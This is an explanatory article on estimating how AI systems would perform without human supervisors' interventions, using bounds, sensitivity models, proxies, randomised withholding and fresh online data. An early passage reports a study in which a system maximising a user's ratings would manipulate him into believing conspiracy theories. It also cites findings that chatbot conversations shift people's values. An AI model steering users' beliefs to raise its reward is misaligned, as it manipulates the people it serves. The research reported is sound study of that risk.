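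Some evidence suggests that preferences themselves also change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations altered people's moral judgements and that the changes were still present about two weeks later, though only 47 people completed the follow-up. In experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so these experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

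In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their judgements, and they let the AI's actions change θ. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first rate being shown them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100 each time. A system trained to maximise the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

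Using only Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If developers first measure them when he is already a believer, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. Retraining on newer ratings may not help either, because Bob would confirm that he likes what he sees.

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to the "natural reward evolution", which is how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. In causal inference, this is called a potential outcome. An analyst could estimate its average with g-computation if the three assumptions held and the log contained preferences over time and included people the system had left alone. A company whose users have all relied on its assistant for years has no such people in its log.

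Even a perfect estimate doesn't settle which preferences should count. Suppose the complaints log records whether customers consider a complaint resolved, and earlier phone calls from the supervisor have raised their expectations. Without help, the assistant might satisfy 60% of customers who have never had a call but only 40% of otherwise similar customers who have. If the company chose at random whom to call, both figures can be identified from the log. The 40% predicts how the customers who were called would react if the calls stopped now, and the 60% predicts how they would have reacted if the calls had never begun. Neither figure shows whether the calls made customers too demanding or taught them to expect decent service.

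Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story behind their formal examples, while keeping the numbers the same, can make the system's influence seem desirable. They compared eight possible training goals, including maximising people's initial, current or final preferences. Each goal either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

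## What can be learned when the assumptions fail, and what data would restore them?

When an assumption fails, we can still use a log to rule out some answers, though we may not be able to narrow them to one. Suppose the supervisor steps in late on every escalated complaint, so the log doesn't show how such complaints end without her. Without early help, 60% of complaints escalate, and the assistant alone resolves 90% of the rest. If it could resolve none of the escalated complaints, the value of never stepping in would be 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36. If it could resolve all of them, the value would be 0.96. Every value from 0.36 to 0.96 is consistent with the log, and a longer log of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

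### Bounds

Statisticians call the ends of such a range bounds, and an extra assumption can bring them closer together. For example, if late help never prevents a resolution, the assistant alone could resolve at most 60% of escalated complaints, the share that end well with the supervisor's help. The upper bound then drops from 0.96 to 0.72.

Bounds are also useful when the supervisor leaves some escalated complaints alone for unrecorded reasons. In the earlier variant with furious and mildly annoyed customers, the usual methods gave a value of 0.63 for never stepping in, instead of the true 0.54. The supervisor left 20% of escalated complaints alone, and 45% of those ended in a resolution. Without exchangeability, we can conclude only that at least 0.2 × 0.45 = 9% of escalated complaints would end well without late help. The other 80%, where she stepped in, could all fail or all succeed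 without it, so the rate lies between 9% and 89%. If calm complaints have no hidden confounder, the value of never stepping in is therefore between 0.41 and 0.89. This range contains the true value but is too wide for most decisions.

The economist Charles Manski introduced this kind of calculation in 1990. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, extend it to sequences of decisions. They assume that a hidden factor may influence one intervention and the state that follows, but has no later effect except through that state. A brief flare-up of symptoms on the day of a visit fits this assumption. Chronic frailty doesn't, because it would also affect later stages directly. The calculation works backwards:

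1. For each state and intervention, find all the probabilities of the next state that the log allows. If the analyst has ruled out a hidden factor at that step, only the logged probabilities qualify. Otherwise each probability has a range, like the 9% to 89% above. If the log has no such cases, any probabilities are possible.
2. At the last decision, find the allowed probabilities that give the lowest average outcome, and separately those that give the highest.
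3. Carry both values back to the previous decision and repeat.

In symbols, the lower bound for a regime in state s is

V_t(s) = min_q Σ_s′ q(s′) × V_(t+1)(s′),

where q ranges over the allowed probabilities under the regime's intervention. The upper bound uses the maximum instead. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that each end is the true value in some causal model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the log perfectly. Nobody can narrow the range without further assumptions or different data.

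A standard invented example of a million patients with HIV illustrates this. Patients may receive treatment at each of two visits, and the outcome is their CD4 count. A hidden factor may influence the first treatment and the viral load at the second visit. Under constant treatment, the average CD4 count is 130.2 for patients with a low viral load at the second visit and 162.8 for those with a high viral load. In the data, 19.6% of all patients received the first treatment and then had a low viral load. Another 50% didn't receive the first treatment, so if everyone had received it, the share with a low viral load could be anywhere from 19.6% to 69.6%. Weighting the two average counts by these shares gives the bounds in the first row.

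| Strategy | Lower bound | G-formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at both visits | 140.1 | 150.1 | 156.4 |
| Treat at the second visit only | 118.6 | 125.0 | 134.9 |
| Treat at the first visit only | 115.2 | 125.0 | 131.4 |
| Never treat | 93.7 | 100.0 | 109.8 |

Even the worst case for treating at both visits is better than the best case for any other strategy, so the hidden factor can't change the recommendation.

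When the ranges overlap, Alvarez and Ferrando choose the regime with the best worst case. In their second example, for patients in a middle state, the g-formula gives a higher value for standard treatment than for intensive treatment (0.683 against 0.615). But only 30% of these patients received standard treatment, so its worst case is lower (0.485 against 0.551), and they choose intensive treatment. This rule tends to favour whatever people did most often, because the log limits how bad the worst case can be for common actions more than for rare ones. A company that used it could copy the supervisor's habits without learning whether they were good. The method also treats the log's frequencies as exact, so a real log would add sampling error to these ranges.

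### Limiting the influence of a hidden factor

Bounds without any limit on the hidden factor allow for extreme cases, such as a supervisor who helps exactly those customers who would otherwise have had no chance. A sensitivity model rules out such extremes by limiting how strongly the factor can sway the intervention. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, measure this with a number Γ. If two cases have the same recorded history but different values u and u′ of the hidden factor, then

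odds(help | history, u) / odds(help | history, u′) ≤ Γ.

When Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence. In the earlier example, the supervisor helped 95% of furious customers and 65% of mild ones. The odds of help were therefore 19 and 1.86, and their ratio gives a Γ of about 10.2.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the limit also applies to the complaints themselves. The odds that helped complaints would have ended well without help can differ from the odds for unhelped complaints by at most a factor of Γ. This gives the following ranges for never stepping in:

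| Assumed Γ | Value of never stepping in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.55–0.71 |
| 3 | 0.52–0.76 |
| 10.2 | 0.45–0.84 |
| No limit | 0.41–0.89 |

The range for Γ = 2 excludes the true value of 0.54, so a limit that is too optimistic can still mislead. The company can't tell from the log which limit is right. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking people who know how the decisions were made, such as doctors. The company could also compare possible unrecorded factors with a recorded one. Escalation multiplies the odds of late help by 16, so it could ask whether anything unrecorded might matter that much.

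A hidden factor becomes much more harmful when it acts at every step. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a process in which the interventions have no effect. A coin toss determines both the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and how likely people are to intervene. With Γ = 2, they intervene 59% of the time in cases that will end well and 41% of the time in cases that will end badly. Among cases with an intervention at all T steps, good endings outnumber bad ones by Γ^(T/2) to 1. For ten steps that is 32 to 1, so always intervening appears to succeed 97% of the time instead of 50%. The small errors in the propensities at each step multiply in the weights, and bounds that allow for them have to widen in the same way.

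Namkoong and colleagues therefore calculate bounds for processes in which the hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known time. In their sepsis example, an illness missing from the records may influence whether doctors start antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows recorded measurements. When they simulated such patients with a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that starting antibiotics was better for every assumed Γ up to 5.6. With a cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each weighted outcome by Γ, this conclusion held only up to 1.75.

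Both of their test cases met the one-decision condition by design. A case where a supervisor hears the customer's voice throughout a call wouldn't meet it, and extending the method to even a few confounded decisions makes the optimisation problem harder. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) instead limits the hidden factor's influence in each period and derives bounds for several such models. This allows for factors that persist, but the analyst has to justify a limit for every period.

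### Using two proxies for a hidden factor

Proximal methods can give a single estimate despite a hidden factor, if the log contains two kinds of proxy for it. Gao, Bai and Cui (2025), in *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describe these for repeated decisions:

- A *treatment-inducing proxy* can influence the intervention, but affects the outcome only through the intervention.
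- An *outcome-inducing proxy* can be related to the outcome, but neither the current intervention nor the other proxy affects it.

A study of an arthritis drug used both a blood test for inflammation, which doctors often look at before choosing a treatment, and the patients' own rating of their condition, which doctors seldom use directly.

In the complaints example, suppose the supervisor's screen shows whether a call is loud but not the customer's old survey score, which is in the log. Furious customers are more likely both to shout and to have given a low score.

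| Escalated complaints | Low survey score | Resolved without late help |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone, quiet call | 23% | 48% |
| Left alone, loud call | 35% | 40% |
| All | 50% | Unknown |

Between the first two rows, the share of low scores rises by 12 percentage points and the resolution rate falls by 8. Extending the line through these two rows to a 50% share of low scores gives a resolution rate of 30% and the correct value of never stepping in, 0.54. The analyst doesn't need to know which customers were furious. A straight line is correct here because there are only two types of customer.

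The method depends on conditions that can't be verified from the log. Among customers with the same mood and recorded history, the volume of the call must be unrelated to the survey score and to how the complaint would end. That would fail if the assistant offered larger refunds to customers who shout. The proxies must also carry enough information about everything hidden, a condition known as completeness. Two volume levels and two survey scores wouldn't be enough for three types of customer. Positivity must also hold for each type, so the method can't help if the supervisor always intervenes when a customer is furious.

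The estimates can also be very imprecise. If the first two rows came from 75 quiet and 45 loud calls, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. With several decisions, the analyst has to solve a series of such problems, each using the answer to another. Gao and colleagues explain that this amplifies the noise. Their method divides the estimation between two kinds of equation to reduce this effect. For K decisions, there are K + 1 sets of models, and getting any one set right could make the estimate consistent. They tested the method in numerical experiments, so its value for logs of human decisions is still unclear.

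### Withholding help at random

New data can replace many of these assumptions. Suppose the supervisor would normally step in on all 600 escalated complaints without early help, and the company randomly withholds her help from 5% of them. About 9 of these 30 complaints would be resolved, a rate of 30% with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The estimated value of never stepping in would then be 0.54, give or take 0.10, whereas before the experiment it could have been anything from 0.36 to 0.96. By withholding her help, the company would lose about 9 resolutions. Halving the margin of error would take 120 complaints and lose about 36.

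The random draw is even more informative if the supervisor first records whether she would step in. In the variant with furious customers, 26% of the escalated complaints she wanted to help with would end well without her, compared with 45% of those she would leave alone. Her intention therefore contains information about the customer that is missing from the rest of the log. Bareinboim and colleagues describe policies that use a decision-maker's first intention in this way, and a form of randomisation for learning those policies.

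Companies can also withhold a prediction instead of the help itself. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a score retrained on all recent patients would underestimate their risk without aspirin. The researchers propose that doctors treat a random group using best practice but no score, and that developers train the next version on that group. Training only on untreated patients who had a score wouldn't work, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

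Women in this holdout group are more likely to miss aspirin they need. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout group can be less ethical, because the errors of an outdated or badly retrained score affect everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from holding people out grows only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population eight times as large would have about four times the total harm, so the average harm per person falls. This argument concerns total harm, so it doesn't show that the arrangement is fair to the people in the group, and it assumes that the score improves treatment.

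Pausing an intervention for everyone would also produce the missing data. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that a pause can leave a whole team without work, whereas a randomised trial can keep the workload the same. They discuss hospitals that phone every discharged patient whose risk score is above a fixed threshold, which rules out weighting the data collected before a trial. After a trial, developers normally test a model only on the patients who received no call. Chen and colleagues use both groups, reweighting the treated patients to resemble those who would or wouldn't have had a bad outcome without the call. In their experiments, this picked the better of several models more reliably than using the control group alone. The method requires good estimates of the untreated risk and of the call's effect.

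Whether withholding help is acceptable depends on how much people could lose and whether the loss can be reversed. A company can often refund a customer the next day, although the experiment then measures the effect of a delay rather than of no help. The experiment shouldn't include a customer who mentions suicide. Randomisation is easier to justify when help is scarce. If the supervisor has time for only 570 of the 600 complaints, drawing lots doesn't increase the number that go without help, though if she had decided herself, she might have left out the 30 that needed it least.

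Developers often can't run a new trial each time they change a model. *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes using earlier trials to calculate bounds on outcomes under a new model. One of its assumptions is that when a model gives no alert, people act as they would without a model. Researchers can partly check this by comparing outcomes under two earlier models in cases where neither gave an alert.

### When randomisation isn't acceptable

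Developers can test dangerous situations in a simulation. This works best for software, because they can run an agent's commands on a copy of the computer without harming anyone. Jackson and colleagues, who train the coding model Composer, find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, and warn that simulated users always introduce some error. The company could therefore use simulated customers to find replies that cause obvious trouble, but the 30% resolution rate would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

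Fixed thresholds offer another substitute. If a filter blocks every answer with a risk score above 0.90, answers at 0.89 and 0.91 are probably very similar, except that users see only the first. Comparing what happens after each gives the effect of blocking answers near the threshold. This method, called regression discontinuity, doesn't show what would happen if users saw an answer with a score of 0.99.

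Frequent updates complicate the comparison, because earlier cases influence the model and threshold applied to later cases. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, solve this by working out the score each patient would have received under the models and thresholds used for other patients. They simulated a programme that refers patients to preventive care and adjusts its threshold to keep referrals at 30%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points near the final threshold, compared with a true effect of 24.7. They tested the method only in simulations, and using it requires developers to keep every old model and threshold.

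Differences between reviewers can also replace a coin toss. Suppose two supervisors split the escalated complaints at random. The stricter one helps with all complaints from furious customers and 90% of those from mild ones, while the more lenient one helps with 90% and 40%. Overall, the stricter supervisor helps with 95% of complaints and resolves 59%, and the more lenient one helps with 65% and resolves 52%. The stricter supervisor therefore helps 30 percentage points more often and resolves 7 points more complaints, so help raises the resolution rate by about 23 points (7 ÷ 30) for the complaints on which the two disagree.

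This estimate is closer to the true average effect of 30 points than the 13 points in the raw log, but it measures the effect only for complaints on which the two supervisors disagree. Most of these come from mild customers, who benefit less. The comparison also requires that the supervisors be equally good at helping, and that the stricter one step in whenever the other would. Complaints must be assigned at random, because a manager who sent the hardest cases to the stricter supervisor would bring back the confounding. Many companies could assign complaints this way without deliberately withholding help from anyone. Statisticians call the random assignment an instrument, and Alvarez and Ferrando cite related methods for learning whole regimes from such variation.

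### What a log should record

Most of these methods need information that only exists if someone records it at the time.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The action the system proposed, before anyone changed it | Separating the system's choices from people's corrections |
| Who or what intervened, and what they did | Distinguishing a refund from an apology, and one reviewer from another |
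| The stated reason, including for decisions not to intervene | Adjusting for more of what drove the decision |
| What the person or system could see at that moment | Checking whether a recorded factor could have influenced the decision |
| The probability of each automated choice | Weighting without having to estimate the propensities |
| Any random draw, and what the person intended beforehand | Estimating effects for the cases people would normally help |
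| The model version, score and threshold | Comparing cases on either side of a threshold that moves |

The company should log the original proposal before the reviewer opens it. It should also save what was on the screen, because reviewers may give a convenient explanation instead of the real one. These records can contain private information about customers and reviewers, which is a reason to limit access and delete them when they are no longer useful.

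### Fresh data or old logs

Some developers continually collect new logs instead of correcting old ones. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Cursor released the resulting version in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers can accept or reject each suggestion.

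In a simplified version of the training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The training method requires suggestions from the current version of the model, because after each update the old suggestions no longer represent what it would do. Cursor therefore releases the update to users and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it did make. Together these figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions as before, with far fewer rejected ones.

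Composer follows a similar cycle, which also includes tests before each release. In a randomised comparison with users, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Fresh data avoid extreme weights, because the model being trained also produced the log. But acceptance shows only that a programmer wanted the suggestion at that moment, not that the code was good. The data can also become less informative over time. If the model stops making some kind of suggestion, users have no chance to accept it, even if they now would.

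More importantly, fresh data still reflect the effects of human help. Even if the company retrained its assistant every day, it would have to withhold some of the supervisor's help at random to learn how the latest version performed alone. Fast retraining also exposes users to every mistake in a new version before anyone has measured the consequences, and it is impossible when outcomes take years to appear.

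Old logs remain useful for deciding where to experiment. In the original complaints log, the supervisor gave late help to 80% of escalated complaints and 20% of calm ones. If the company doubts that it recorded all her reasons, the escalated complaints contribute 48 percentage points to the width of the bounds for never stepping in, and the calm ones contribute 8. Withholding help at random from escalated complaints would therefore address six times as much of the uncertainty, though it could also do more harm to each customer affected.
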